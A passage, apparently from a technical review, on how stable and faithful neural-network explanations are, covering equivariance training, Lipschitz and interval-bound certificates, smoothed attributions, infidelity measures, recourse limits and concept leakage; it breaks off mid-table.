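A heat map should not always stay the same. If someone flips a photograph of a dog standing on the left, the dog is now on the right, and the highlighted region should move with it. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, train networks for this property, called equivariance. For a transformation *t*, such as a flip, a rotation or a shift, they want

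$$E(t(x))\approx t(E(x))$$

The explanations come from a search rather than from gradients. The method divides the image into 16 regions and reveals them one at a time, each time choosing the region that best supports the predicted class, until the visible regions alone give that class a score of 0.7. The ordered list of regions is the explanation. During training, the network receives a transformed copy of the image. One penalty applies whenever another region scores higher than the one that corresponds to the original choice, and a second applies if the complete list does not reach 0.7 on the copy.

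Jiao and colleagues apply this penalty only to images that the network classifies correctly and confidently, and only when the explanation covers a small area. This keeps training from reinforcing a bad explanation.

They measured stability as the overlap between explanations before and after a horizontal flip, minus a penalty for explanations that cover too much of the image. On 100 ImageNet classes, the score for ViT-B/16 rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 93.60% to 93.32%. Two earlier methods that align gradient-based maps gave scores of 0.14 and 0.13. Part of the gain may come from the penalty, since the average explanation shrank from 55% of the image to 31% in a related test on the full ImageNet. The preprint still contains drafting notes, including a reminder to insert a metric's name, so its numbers may change.

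Training explanations to follow flips and rotations differs from training them to resist an attacker. A flip or rotation visibly changes almost every pixel, and the designer knows the list of transformations in advance, whereas an attacker chooses the most damaging of countless invisible changes. The penalty never compares an image with its close neighbours, so a network's explanations can move correctly with every flip even if the network has high curvature around each image.

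The training also helps the explanation method it uses more than others. Jiao and colleagues checked how often the highlighted region landed on the labelled object. With their own search method, the rate rose from 82.4% to 89.1% of images on ViT-B/16. With Grad-ECLIP, a gradient-based method, it fell from 86.6% to 86.4%, although a larger share of the map's total weight was on the object.

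## Proved limits on how far an explanation can move

When a search for a harmful input change fails, as that of Mehrpanah and colleagues apparently did, a better search might still succeed. A certificate, by contrast, proves that no change up to a given size can move the explanation further than a given amount, so it covers attacks that nobody has tried and attackers who know the defence in full. It does not cover larger changes, or changes that are small only by some other measure. A certificate for the label, like that of Cohen and colleagues, does not protect the explanation against a prediction-preserving attack.

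### A bound for self-explaining networks

Suppose that a concept value *h_i* and its weight θ_i have the Lipschitz constants *L_h* and *L_θ*. An input change of size ε then changes them by at most *L_h*ε and *L_θ*ε. If the weight changes by *a* and the concept by *b*, the contribution moves from θ_i*h_i* to (θ_i + *a*)(*h_i* + *b*). The difference is θ_i*b* + *h_i a* + *ab*, and therefore

$$|\text{change in contribution}| \le |\theta_i|\,L_h\,\epsilon + |h_i|\,L_\theta\,\epsilon + L_h L_\theta\,\epsilon^2$$

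This derivation is an illustration and does not come from a paper. With θ_i = 2, h_i = 1, L_h = 1, L_θ = 3 and ε = 0.1, the three terms are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.03, which sum to 0.53. The contribution starts at 2, so it must stay between 1.47 and 2.53 whatever the attacker does.

Both stages need a limit. Without one on the encoder, an attacker can make the first term as large as they like, which is the gap that Zheng and colleagues exploited. The stability condition P3 could supply the other limit if it held with a known *L* throughout the neighbourhood, but the stability penalty does not provide such an *L*. With one, the weights could change at most *L* times as fast as the concepts, so a limit on the encoder would also limit the weights.

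A user may care more about which contribution is largest than about the exact values. For the image of a 9, the loop contributed 1.8 and the stroke 1.2. With the same two constants, the loop's contribution can fall by at most 4.7ε + 3ε² and the stroke's can rise by at most 3.9ε + 3ε². These changes add up to less than the gap of 0.6 when ε is at most 0.066, so the loop provably remains the main reason up to that size. If ε is an ℓ2 distance and brightness runs from 0 to 1, the guarantee covers a change of only 17 brightness steps out of 255 in one pixel, or 0.6 of a step in all 784 pixels, even though the constants are fairly small.

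### Layers with a known limit

Using the bound requires knowing *L_h* and *L_θ*. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build networks whose constant is known in advance. For layers applied in sequence, the product of their constants is an upper bound on the constant of the whole network. The constant of a linear layer is the largest factor by which its weight matrix stretches any vector, and the constant of a ReLU is 1. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each therefore give a bound of 1,024. For an ordinary network, this bound is usually far above the true constant, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most.

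Designers therefore keep every layer at a constant of 1. Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways to do so:

- A penalty during training pushes each weight matrix *W* towards *W*ᵀ*W* = *I*, which holds for matrices that preserve lengths. The result is only approximate, so the constant may end up slightly above 1.
- The network learns unrestricted numbers, and a fixed formula converts them into a permitted matrix. The simplest formula divides the matrix by its largest stretching factor.
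- The training algorithm starts from length-preserving matrices and takes only steps that keep them so.

Once a network's Lipschitz constant *L* is known, certifying a label takes one pass through the network. If the highest score exceeds the second highest by *M*, no change with an ℓ2 size below *M*/(*L*√2) can alter the label. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary network led by 10.2 points on a small colour photograph, but a change of about 0.07 was enough to erase the lead. For the same photograph, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was certified against changes smaller than 0.24. The method does not suit every architecture, since standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

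In a self-explaining network, an encoder built this way directly limits how far part of the explanation can move, because its outputs are the concept values that the user sees. A gradient map has no such guarantee, because a Lipschitz constant limits the gradient's length but not how abruptly it can change. For example, dividing the output of the two-input network 4 ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂) by 5 gives it a Lipschitz constant of 1 for positive inputs, but its gradient still jumps from (0.8, −0.6) to (0, 0.2) as *x*₁ drops below *x*₂.

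Limited networks may have steadier maps in practice. Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, compared them with ordinary networks on four image sets. They scored stability as 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps of nearby images, so lower is better:

| Data | Limited network | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.59 | 0.91 |
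| CelebA (faces) | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Cats and dogs | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| ImageNet | 0.60 | 0.74 |

These measurements do not certify any limit, and a score of 0.60 still means a correlation of only 0.40. On ImageNet, the limited network was 67% accurate, against 75% for the ordinary one, and doubling the limited network's parameters raised its accuracy to 70%. Training took three to six times as long. Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues also found an advantage for limited networks in *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020), but they compared explanations of the same image across models trained on different parts of the data. That comparison measures agreement between models rather than stability when the input changes.

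### A limited encoder before a prototype classifier

In April 2026, Khalid and Paaßen applied the idea to the encoder of a prototype network, which picks the class of the closest prototype (*Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training*). They proved that if the label is safe against any change of size ε in the encoder's output, and the encoder has Lipschitz constant *L*, then the label is safe against any change of size ε/*L* in the image. For example, if *L* = 2 and the label is safe against changes of size 0.5 in the encoder's output, it is safe against changes of size 0.25 in the image.

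This guarantee concerns the label. In the tested version, it would also protect one part of the explanation, the closest prototype, although the paper does not make this point. Each class had a single prototype, so if the label stays the same, the closest prototype does too. The distances that the user sees may still change, by up to *L* times the change in the image. In PrototypeDL, which had 15 prototypes, an unchanged label did not guarantee an unchanged closest prototype.

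The theorem needs a value of *L*, however, and Khalid and Paaßen did not calculate one for their trained encoder. They aimed for *L* = 1. For each training image, they made one copy with random noise and added a penalty if the outputs for the two images were further apart than the images were. Random noise is a poor test of the worst case. For example, an encoder that stretches one of 784 directions tenfold and ignores all the others has *L* = 10. Because noise spreads over all directions, the outputs for a typical noisy copy and its original would be only about 0.36 times as far apart as the images. Only about one noisy copy in 200 would exceed the limit of 1, but an attacker would deliberately change the image in the stretched direction.

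Khalid and Paaßen tested the labels with FGSM, a single-step attack, but did not attack the explanations. Combining prototypes with the penalty kept more accuracy than either did alone, but on colour photographs, changes that a person would ignore still flipped the label. They call the robustness unsatisfactory for interpretability.

Software can also produce wrong guarantees from a sound theorem. A common algorithm for computing the largest stretching factor approaches the true value from below, so if it stops early, *L* is too small and the certified distance is too large. Brau and colleagues describe a check that found exploitable errors in one published certifier. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a distance of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that distance.

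### Explanations built from the model's outputs

Some post-hoc methods use only the model's outputs, and for these a limit on the outputs does carry over. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions*, proved this for several of them. The simplest kind scores a feature by the difference between the output with it and the output without it. If the input changes by ε, each of these outputs changes by at most *L*ε, so their difference changes by at most 2*L*ε. SHAP averages such differences over many sets of features, and an average cannot change more than its largest member. For all *d* features together,

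$$\|E(x)-E(x')\|_2 \le 2\sqrt{d}\,L\,\|x-x'\|_2$$

RISE, a method that averages outputs instead of differences, has half this limit. The factor is 6 for a table with nine features, which may be small enough to be useful. It is 56 for an image with 784 pixels, and each pixel's score could change by 2*L*ε. Hundreds of pixels share the credit for one prediction, so most of their scores are small and the guarantee rules out few changes to them.

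The bound also assumes exact SHAP values, without sampling noise. The theory can fail to apply to LIME, which has an option to sort the feature values of tabular data into bins. With this option, two almost identical inputs on either side of a bin's edge can get completely different explanations, however smooth the classifier is.

So far, this is a worst-case guarantee. Khan and colleagues also wanted to cover models whose outputs change slowly for most inputs but not for all. They used probabilistic Lipschitzness, which requires that

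$$\mathbb{P}\big[\,|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,\|x-x'\| \;\big|\; \|x-x'\|\le r\,\big] \ge 1-\alpha$$

for two random inputs from the data. If α is 0.01, at most one in a hundred nearby pairs breaks the limit. This suits the two borrowers with nearly identical finances, because both are ordinary applicants. It gives no protection against an attacker, who needs only one bad neighbour and can construct an input that would never occur in the data. SHAP also runs the model on inputs with missing features, which may be just as unusual, so the theorem for SHAP guarantees a probability that can be lower than 1 − α. For RISE, they proved only the worst-case version.

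In their experiments, a stronger limit on a four-layer network made explanations of similar inputs more alike. To test the bound, they set *r* to the median distance between training examples, so half of all pairs counted as close. The observed stability always exceeded the guaranteed minimum. The average gap ranged from 0.003 to 0.761 on a probability scale, depending on the model, data and method, so the bound was very loose for some models.

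### Interval bounds on the gradient

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, certify the gradient map itself. They replace each pixel value with an interval containing every value an attacker could choose, then calculate an interval for every unit in the network, layer by layer. They then compute the gradient backwards through the layers, again using intervals instead of single numbers. This gives a lower and an upper limit for each pixel's gradient. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as four ordinary passes through the network.

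If each input of the two-input network can change by up to 0.004 from (1.01, 1), *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between 0.002 and 0.018. This is always positive, so the first ReLU stays on and the map is exactly (4, −3) throughout. If each input can change by up to 0.1, *x*₁ − *x*₂ lies between −0.19 and 0.21, and the ReLU may be on or off. The method then gives intervals of 0 to 4 for the first entry and −3 to 1 for the second. These intervals allow the map (4, 1), although the network can produce only (4, −3) and (0, 1). The limits are correct but wider than necessary, and the excess grows from layer to layer.

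Training can make the intervals narrower. With *v_i^L* and *v_i^U* as the limits for pixel *i*, Wicker and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(f(x)) + \alpha \sum_i \big(v_i^U - v_i^L\big)$$

The second term is an upper limit on how far the explanation can move anywhere in the neighbourhood. Neither the 2018 stability penalty nor adversarial training provides such a limit. If the term reaches zero, the gradient is constant throughout the neighbourhood and the network behaves like a linear model there. At the extreme, the method produces a plain linear classifier.

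On two financial data sets, researchers certified that small changes to a person's data could not push gender into the five most important features, without losing accuracy. On handwritten digits, though, each extra 0.01 in the size of the training intervals lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. On small medical images, accuracy fell by 3% for chest X-rays, 5% for skin conditions and 20% for blood cells, where the share of images with a certificate rose from 0% to 73%. The method could not certify the ordinary network on the X-rays even though that network resisted the attacks well, so a missing certificate doesn't mean that an attack exists.

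On the X-rays, training for certified labels also narrowed the gradient intervals, but they remained about a hundred times as wide as those produced by training on the gradient itself.

The certified share for images covers only permitted changes that would bring the gradient close to one of 20 target maps. Wicker and colleagues drew up these maps, each with a small square near a corner of the image. A map that moved from the lung to the shoulder would not count as a failure. Their test without a target divides the length of the worst gradient by the length of the original and treats a ratio below 2 as safe. This is lenient, because a gradient that reversed direction but kept its length would have a ratio of 1 and pass.

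As with curvature, shrinking all gradients would lower this penalty without making a normalised heat map more stable. The classification error counteracts this shrinking, and an appendix gives a method for certifying the angle between two maps instead.

The same calculation can put intervals around the network's parameters. On the skin and X-ray data, it covered changes of up to 2.5% to every weight, which gives some protection against slight tampering with a finished model. Swapping a bird classifier's prototypes for pieces of cars is a change far outside this range. The method doesn't handle pooling or batch normalisation, which most image classifiers use, and Wicker and colleagues could not scale it to a network as large as VGG-16.

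### Smoothed attributions

Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size. Zhang, Hu and colleagues used it in 2026 to certify the labels of concept bottleneck models. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, had already extended it from labels to heat maps. Their method, Sparsified SmoothGrad, has three steps:

1. Make many copies of the image and add Gaussian noise of strength σ to each.
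2. Compute the gradient map of each copy, set the highest scores (the top 10%, for example) to 1 and set the rest to 0.
3. Average the maps.

A pixel's final score is the share of noisy copies in which it ranked in the top 10%. This share cannot change quickly. If the image moves by a distance that is small compared with σ, the noisy copies of the new image are mostly ones that the old image could have produced too. For a score *s*, the quantity Φ⁻¹(*s*) changes by at most ρ/σ when the image moves by an ℓ2 distance ρ. At worst, one pixel falls by this amount while another rises by it, so pixel *i* stays ahead of pixel *j* if

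$$\Phi^{-1}(s_i)-\Phi^{-1}(s_j)\ge \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}$$

With scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the left side is 1.28, and the order is safe up to a distance of 0.64σ.

To guarantee that at least *i* of an explanation's top *K* pixels stay in the top *K* after an attack, the method compares the pixels ranked *i* and 2*K* − *i*. Suppose *K* is 10 and *i* is 8. If only 7 pixels stayed, three new ones would have entered from below tenth place, so at least one would have come from rank 13 or lower. At least one of the original top 8 would also have dropped out. A pixel from rank 13 or lower would then have overtaken one of the top 8, which is impossible if the 8th pixel is certain to stay ahead of the 12th and everything below it.

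In practice, the averages come from a limited number of copies, so each score has a margin of error:

$$c=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\big(2n/(1-p)\big)}{2q}}$$

Here *n* is the number of pixel values, *q* the number of copies and *p* the probability that all the scores are within the margin. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With the 50 copies typical of ordinary SmoothGrad, *c* is 0.395 at 95% probability. Two scores would then have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is too large a gap to be useful. Levine and colleagues took 8,192 copies, which reduces *c* to 0.031 but requires 8,192 gradients per explanation.

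This guarantee is probabilistic in a different sense from Khan and colleagues' guarantee. The 5% risk comes from unlucky noise, and the user can reduce it. Raising the probability to 99.9% only increases *c* to 0.035. When the scores are within their margins, the guarantee covers every image within the distance ρ, including the worst one. In the data-based version, the exceptions are inputs that an attacker can look for.

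Ordinary SmoothGrad, scaled to run from 0 to 1, gave no useful guarantee even with 8,192 copies. Setting the scores to 0 or 1 in the second step made a useful guarantee possible, but the map no longer distinguishes a pixel that always ranks first from one that always just reaches the top 10%.

Levine and colleagues also attacked a slightly relaxed version of their method on CIFAR-10, using a smooth substitute network. The relaxed method was clearly more robust than ordinary SmoothGrad, but only about as robust as a variant that averages squared gradients and has no useful certificate. Smoothing seems to account for much of the actual robustness, and sparsifying the scores makes it possible to prove some of that robustness.

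### How large the guaranteed changes are

The certificates use different distances, so it helps to convert them into brightness steps. The table assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| Guarantee or attack | Limit | Steps if one value changes | Steps if all values change equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient intervals, medical images (Wicker and colleagues) | 0.025 per value | 6 | 6 |
| Label of one CIFAR-10 photograph (Brau and colleagues) | 0.24 in total (ℓ2) | 61 | 1.1 |
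| Top pixels, ImageNet photographs (Levine and colleagues) | 0.03 in total (ℓ2) | 8 | 0.02 |
| Attack by Ghorbani and colleagues, ImageNet photographs | 8 steps per value | 8 | 8 |

The interval method covers changes nearly as large as those in the 2017 attack, but only for small networks and images of 28 by 28 pixels. For full-size photographs, the ImageNet certificate covers a change of 8 steps in one colour value of one pixel. The 2017 attack could change all 150,528 values by 8 steps, a distance about 400 times as large. The proof for the smoothed map therefore covers only far weaker attacks than the one that first showed saliency maps were fragile.

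None of these distances matches what people consider a small change. If an image of a 9 shifts one pixel to the right, perhaps 50 pixels along its edges flip between black and white. A person would barely notice, but the ℓ2 distance is about 7, far outside any of the certificates. In an X-ray, a faint shadow of 6 brightness steps could be the first sign of disease, but it lies within the interval certificate, which would keep the explanation from changing when it should.

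Text needs a different measure of distance. Brau and colleagues describe certificates that a text's predicted label will stay the same if an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces up to a given number of characters or words. The attack on rationalization models inserted 25 tokens into each review, so a certificate would have to cover at least 25 edits to rule it out. But a single edit, such as adding "not", can reverse a review's meaning.

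## Whether a stable explanation is a true one

The owner of a model could get a perfect stability certificate by showing every user the same heat map, because no change to the image would alter it, but users would learn nothing about their own predictions. In *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) concede that a constant explanation, even a nonsensical one, gets the best possible value, zero, on their own stability score, max-sensitivity. This score is the largest change in the explanation that any input change up to a given size can cause.

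They therefore also measure faithfulness, with a score called infidelity. If the input changes from *x* to *x* − *I*, one can multiply each feature's change by its attribution and add up the results to predict how far the output will fall. Infidelity is the average squared error of this prediction:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top E(x) - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The tester decides which changes *I* to include in the average.

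A constant explanation can be true, as it is for a linear model. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2020), in *On quantitative aspects of model interpretability*, point out that philosophers consider insensitivity to unimportant details a virtue of a good explanation, but that they assume the explanation is true to begin with, which nobody can assume about a heat map.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that robust interpretations should help researchers find the faithful ones, because without robustness several conflicting interpretations can fit the same behaviour. Instability is a reason to doubt an explanation, but an explanation can also be stable because it depends little on the model. Yeh and colleagues tested for this by replacing the last layer of a trained ResNet-50 with random numbers and comparing the heat maps before and after. When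 they ignored the signs of the scores, the rank correlation was 0.57 for gradient maps and 0.62 for SmoothGrad, although the network could no longer classify anything. With the signs included, the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.10.

### The better of two marks

Suppose a college scores its applicants by the better of two exam marks, *f(x)* = max(*x*₁, *x*₂), where *x*₁ is the mark in maths and *x*₂ the mark in physics. An applicant with 81 in maths and 80 in physics scores 81. The gradient is (1, 0), because a slightly better maths mark would raise the score and a slightly better physics mark would not. For an applicant with 80 in maths and 81 in physics, the gradient is (0, 1). The two applicants have almost the same marks and the same score, but the gradient attributes one score entirely to maths and the other entirely to physics.

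An explanation that changes continuously has to mix the two features somewhere between these cases. SmoothGrad with random noise of 10 marks gives maths the weight Φ((*x*₁ − *x*₂)/(10√2)), where Φ is the normal distribution function, and physics gets the rest. For the applicant with 81 and 80, the weights are 0.53 and 0.47. The table compares how well the two explanations predict the effect of a change of 10 marks:

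| Change | Actual effect on the score | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from the blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths rises by 10 | +10 | +10 | +5.3 |
| Maths falls by 10 | −1 | −10 | −5.3 |
| Physics rises by 10 | +9 | 0 | +4.7 |
| Physics falls by 10 | 0 | 0 | −4.7 |

The average squared error is 40.5 for the gradient and 20.3 for the blend. For changes of half a mark, the gradient has no error, while the blend is wrong every time.

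Blending is therefore a mistake if the applicant wants to know which mark the college used, because it used maths and a weight of 0.47 on physics is false. But the blend is a fairer summary of which marks would have mattered if both exams had gone somewhat differently. Neither pair of weights conveys the actual rule, which is that near a tie either mark can raise the score a lot but neither can lower it much by itself.

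### Changing the method or changing the model

The blend is also the exact gradient of a different model, which averages the better mark over random variations in both exams and would give the applicant 86.2 instead of 81. *On the Complexity Faithfulness Trade off of Gradient Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, 2025) calls such a model a surrogate. SmoothGrad removes the grainy detail from a heat map by explaining the surrogate, which makes the heat map less faithful to the real network.

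The college could instead change its rule, for example to

$$f(x) = 10\,\ln\frac{e^{x_1/10}+e^{x_2/10}}{2}$$

This is a smoothed version of the maximum, and its gradient at (81, 80) is (0.52, 0.48). The explanation is now a blend because the score depends on both marks. It is both stable and faithful, but an applicant with marks of 90 and 60 gets a score of 83.6 instead of 90. Training a network for low curvature also smooths the model itself, so the owner can measure any harm to the predictions as lost accuracy. If the owner smooths only the explanation, the predictions stay the same and the user has no easy way to tell that the explanation was smoothed.

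Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, also distinguish an explanation's robustness from its faithfulness. They prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's, so a robust model gets robust explanations "for free". For other models, they prove that smoothing with a kernel, a rule for averaging over nearby inputs, makes explanations strictly more robust. However, an explanation may become less faithful as it becomes more robust. They prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad and support their theory with experiments on six explanation methods and four types of network.

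"For free" means without losing faithfulness, though making the model robust may still reduce its accuracy. A Lipschitz limit on the score is not enough to keep its gradient from jumping, as the college's original rule shows with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

### When smoothing helps

Yeh and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion about smoothing. They measured max-sensitivity and infidelity for several explanations, where lower is better for both:

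| Explanation | Sensitivity, MNIST | Infidelity, MNIST | Sensitivity, ImageNet | Infidelity, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.86 | 4.12 | 1.16 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, smoothed | 0.23 | 1.84 | 0.59 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 2.75 | 0.93 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients, smoothed | 0.22 | 1.52 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Designed for low infidelity | 0.35 | 0.51 | 1.33 | 0.04 |

Smoothing improved both scores, though on ImageNet it barely changed infidelity. The bottom row shows that the two scores can still diverge. On ImageNet, the most faithful explanation was also the least stable. That explanation had an advantage on infidelity, because Yeh and colleagues constructed it to minimise that measure.

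They also proved when smoothing must help. The infidelity of the smoothed explanation is at most

$$\frac{C_2}{1-2\sqrt{C_1}}$$

times the average infidelity of the original explanation at nearby inputs. *C*₁ is small if the model responds to a change *I* in much the same way at all these inputs, compared with the size of the explanation's errors. *C*₂ is small if those errors go in opposite directions and cancel. With *C*₁ = 0.01 and *C*₂ = 0.5, the factor is 0.625, so smoothing removes at least 37.5% of the average infidelity. The formula gives no useful limit once *C*₁ reaches 0.25. Too much smoothing averages over inputs at which the model behaves differently, and the guarantee then disappears.

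The results also depend on how researchers define faithfulness. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) defines it as how close the smoothed map stays to the original gradient, so an unsmoothed map is perfect and smoothing cannot improve it. In its experiments, stronger smoothing lowered faithfulness but made the maps less dependent on the randomness of training. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) tested another smoothing method, MeTFA, which slightly reduced the faithfulness of some explanations on the usual measures but significantly increased it on measures that also cover nearby inputs.

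*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three ways of measuring faithfulness can each rank the same explanations differently, and concludes that researchers need to justify which measure they choose. In the college example, increasing the size of the test from half a mark to 10 marks reverses the ranking.

A good score can accompany a wrong explanation. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez trained a decision tree to identify the copyists of a twelfth-century Bible from ten features of their writing, so they knew the true rules. They then explained one classification with LIME, which fits a simple model to the outputs near an input and measures the fit with an R² score. With the original features, LIME ranked all the features in the true rules at the top, and R² averaged 0.13. When they overwrote three random features with a meaningless value,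 R² rose to 0.39, but in their example LIME got the direction of some effects wrong.

### Advice that has to jump

Someone whose application a model rejects may care less about why than about what they could change to get a different decision. Researchers call the ability to change the decision recourse. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proved that for some models, no attribution method can both provide recourse and change continuously with the input.

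Their main example is a website that checks profile pictures, inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to get a Dutch railway card. Let *d* be the average brightness of the person minus the average brightness of the background. The program accepts the picture if *d*² is at least 5,961, so the two must differ by at least 77 brightness steps.

Suppose that a user can change *d* by up to 100. At *d* = −50, the user has to make the person darker relative to the background, because reaching +77 would take 127 steps. Only darkening works below −23, and only lightening works above 23, so a useful attribution is negative below −23 and positive above 23. If it also changes continuously, it must be zero somewhere between these values, where either change would work but an attribution of zero indicates neither.

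Existing methods fail in the same way. For a rejected picture with a zero gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also scored every pixel zero. SHAP gave all pixels the same tiny negative score, and one version of LIME gave them all the same large positive score. Making every pixel equally lighter or darker does not change the contrast, so none of these maps helps the user.

The theorem uses a general definition of useful advice. A user at *x* can reach any input *y* within a distance δ that meets certain constraints, such as changing only a few features. The user is satisfied if the utility *u(x, y)* of the change is at least τ. An attribution is recourse sensitive if, wherever a satisfactory *y* exists, it points towards one:

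$$E(x) = \alpha\,(y-x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0$$

The length of the attribution does not matter. For every δ > 0 and every τ, there is a continuous model for which no attribution is both recourse sensitive and continuous, provided that:

- the utility depends only on the model's outputs at *x* and *y*
- for some pair of outputs, moving from one to the other satisfies the user, but staying put does not
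- the possible inputs include a straight line longer than δ, along which the constraints let the user move freely

The proof constructs a model whose output is unsatisfactory in the middle of this line and satisfactory towards both ends. The argument is then the same as for the picture.

The theorem does not apply to some models, such as linear classifiers, where the same direction of change always helps. But Fokkema and colleagues expect the conflict in most models in use, because it arises wherever neighbouring inputs need opposite changes and the regions where each change works partly overlap.

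The theorem is about useful advice, not faithfulness. The gradient of *d*² is 2*d*, which is continuous and gives the correct slope everywhere, including at zero. Advice can also be useful without being faithful, as in the college example. If applicants may retake both exams, the advice to improve both marks equally always works and never changes, but it hides which mark counted. If they may retake only one, someone with 90 and 60 who wants a higher score should retake maths, and someone with 60 and 90 should retake physics. Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition for users who can change only one feature, and it rules out continuous advice here.

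They discuss several ways out:

- The designer can restrict the model. If the acceptable inputs form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points, the shortest route into the set changes continuously. The acceptable pictures do not form such a set, because a person can be much darker or much lighter than the background.
- The explanation can use more abstract features. "Increase the contrast" is good advice for every rejected picture, whereas advice about individual pixels has to choose a direction.
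- The explanation can list all the changes that would work. At *d* = 0, the user would see both "darker" and "lighter", and the list can change more gradually than a single recommendation.
- Users can accept jumps if they happen at few inputs. Fokkema and colleagues find this unsatisfactory, because everyone near a jump has close neighbours who receive very different advice.

When the purpose is recourse, they would put recourse ahead of robustness. A user at *d* = −1 and another at *d* = 1 may receive opposite advice, and each can get their picture accepted by following it, but the difference in advice would count as a failure under a stability score.

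### The 2018 faithfulness test

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested the faithfulness of self-explaining networks by removing features or concepts one at a time. They set each relevance weight θ_i to zero, measured how far the predicted class's probability fell, and correlated these drops with the stated relevance. They compared the network with LIME and SHAP on the UCI tables and also tested it with learned concepts on MNIST. They report an advantage for their model.

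Removing a pixel from an ordinary image classifier's input is awkward because another value has to replace it, and even a black pixel carries information. In a self-explaining network, setting θ_i to zero removes the i-th term of the sum and leaves the others unchanged.

Even so, the drops need not match the weights. In the example of the 9, the scores were 2.7 for "9" and 0.55 for "4". If the other digits are negligible, the probability of "9" is 0.90. Removing each concept from both scores gives:

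| Concept removed | Weight for "9" | Contribution to "9" | Change in the probability of "9" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.53 |
| Straight stroke | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.00 |
| Opening at the top | −3.0 | −0.3 | +0.04 |

The stroke has a large weight, but removing it makes no difference because it supports "4" just as much.

A wrong explanation can also pass the test. In an example from Hammer and colleagues, the true relationship is *y* = *x*₁ + 3*x*₂, and at (2, 4) a network outputs the weights 7 and 0. Setting the first weight to zero lowers the output by 14, and setting the second to zero changes nothing, exactly as the explanation implies. But if *x*₂ fell from 4 to 0, the output would fall by 12, because the first weight also depends on *x*₂. The test doesn't detect this dependence because it removes a term from the final sum without changing anything that produced the term.

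For learned concepts, the test shows how much a concept's value affects the prediction, but not what the concept represents. If the concept labelled "loop" responds to thick ink instead, removing it changes the score by the same amount. The concept deletions in the firmware study also have this limit.

### Concepts that carry more than their names

Because of concept leakage, a value in a concept bottleneck model can contain information that the concept's name does not suggest. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) discusses a model that has to use two concepts, "4" and "5", to decide whether a digit is odd or even, on data that contain no 4s or 5s. Both concepts are always absent, so their correct values are useless for the task.

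The model can get around this if its concepts are soft, meaning they can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose the encoder outputs 0.02 for "4" when the digit is even and 0.04 when it is odd. The second stage can then separate the two groups at 0.03. The user sees both concepts as absent and a correct answer. The explanation is also very stable, because the values stay close to zero.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) demonstrated the effect on two artificial data sets whose concept labels contained no information about the class. A model with soft concepts still reached high accuracy. When the researchers rounded the concept values to 0 or 1 (hard concepts), accuracy fell to about 0.5, where it should have been. They also averaged several runs of the concept predictor, with random parts of the network switched off each time. On all their data sets, averaging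 soft values gave higher accuracy than averaging rounded ones, which suggests that the soft averages still leaked information.

Researchers disagree about how well rounding prevents leakage. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), hard concepts cannot leak if the encoder learns them separately from the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) warns that leakage may remain a problem with any form of concept. Sinha and Zhang cite *Promises and Pitfalls* as evidence that hard concepts leak more than soft ones, but that paper attributes the problems it observed to the flexibility of soft concepts. Rounding also makes explanations less stable, because a change from 0.499 to 0.501 switches a concept from absent to present.

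Leakage can also occur between concepts. A value for "black wing" may reveal the colour of the tail, and some of this leakage is legitimate, because birds with black wings often have black tails. *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023) introduced the oracle impurity score, which allows for this by comparing how well the learned concepts predict one another with how well the true labels predict one another.

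A model can pass this check and still rely on the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) compared networks of different depths on images with two objects. The impurity score showed no leakage, but networks with three and seven layers differed greatly in how much their concepts depended on areas outside the relevant region. The score doesn't measure this dependence because it compares concept predictions only with labels. Sinha and Zhang describe a similar experiment in which researchers covered the part of the image that contained a concept, and the models still predicted values for it.

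### What users learn from the explanations

Yeh and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people understand a model. They made images with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained two classifiers. One relied only on the picture and the other only on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations of both models and had to work out which half each model used:

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
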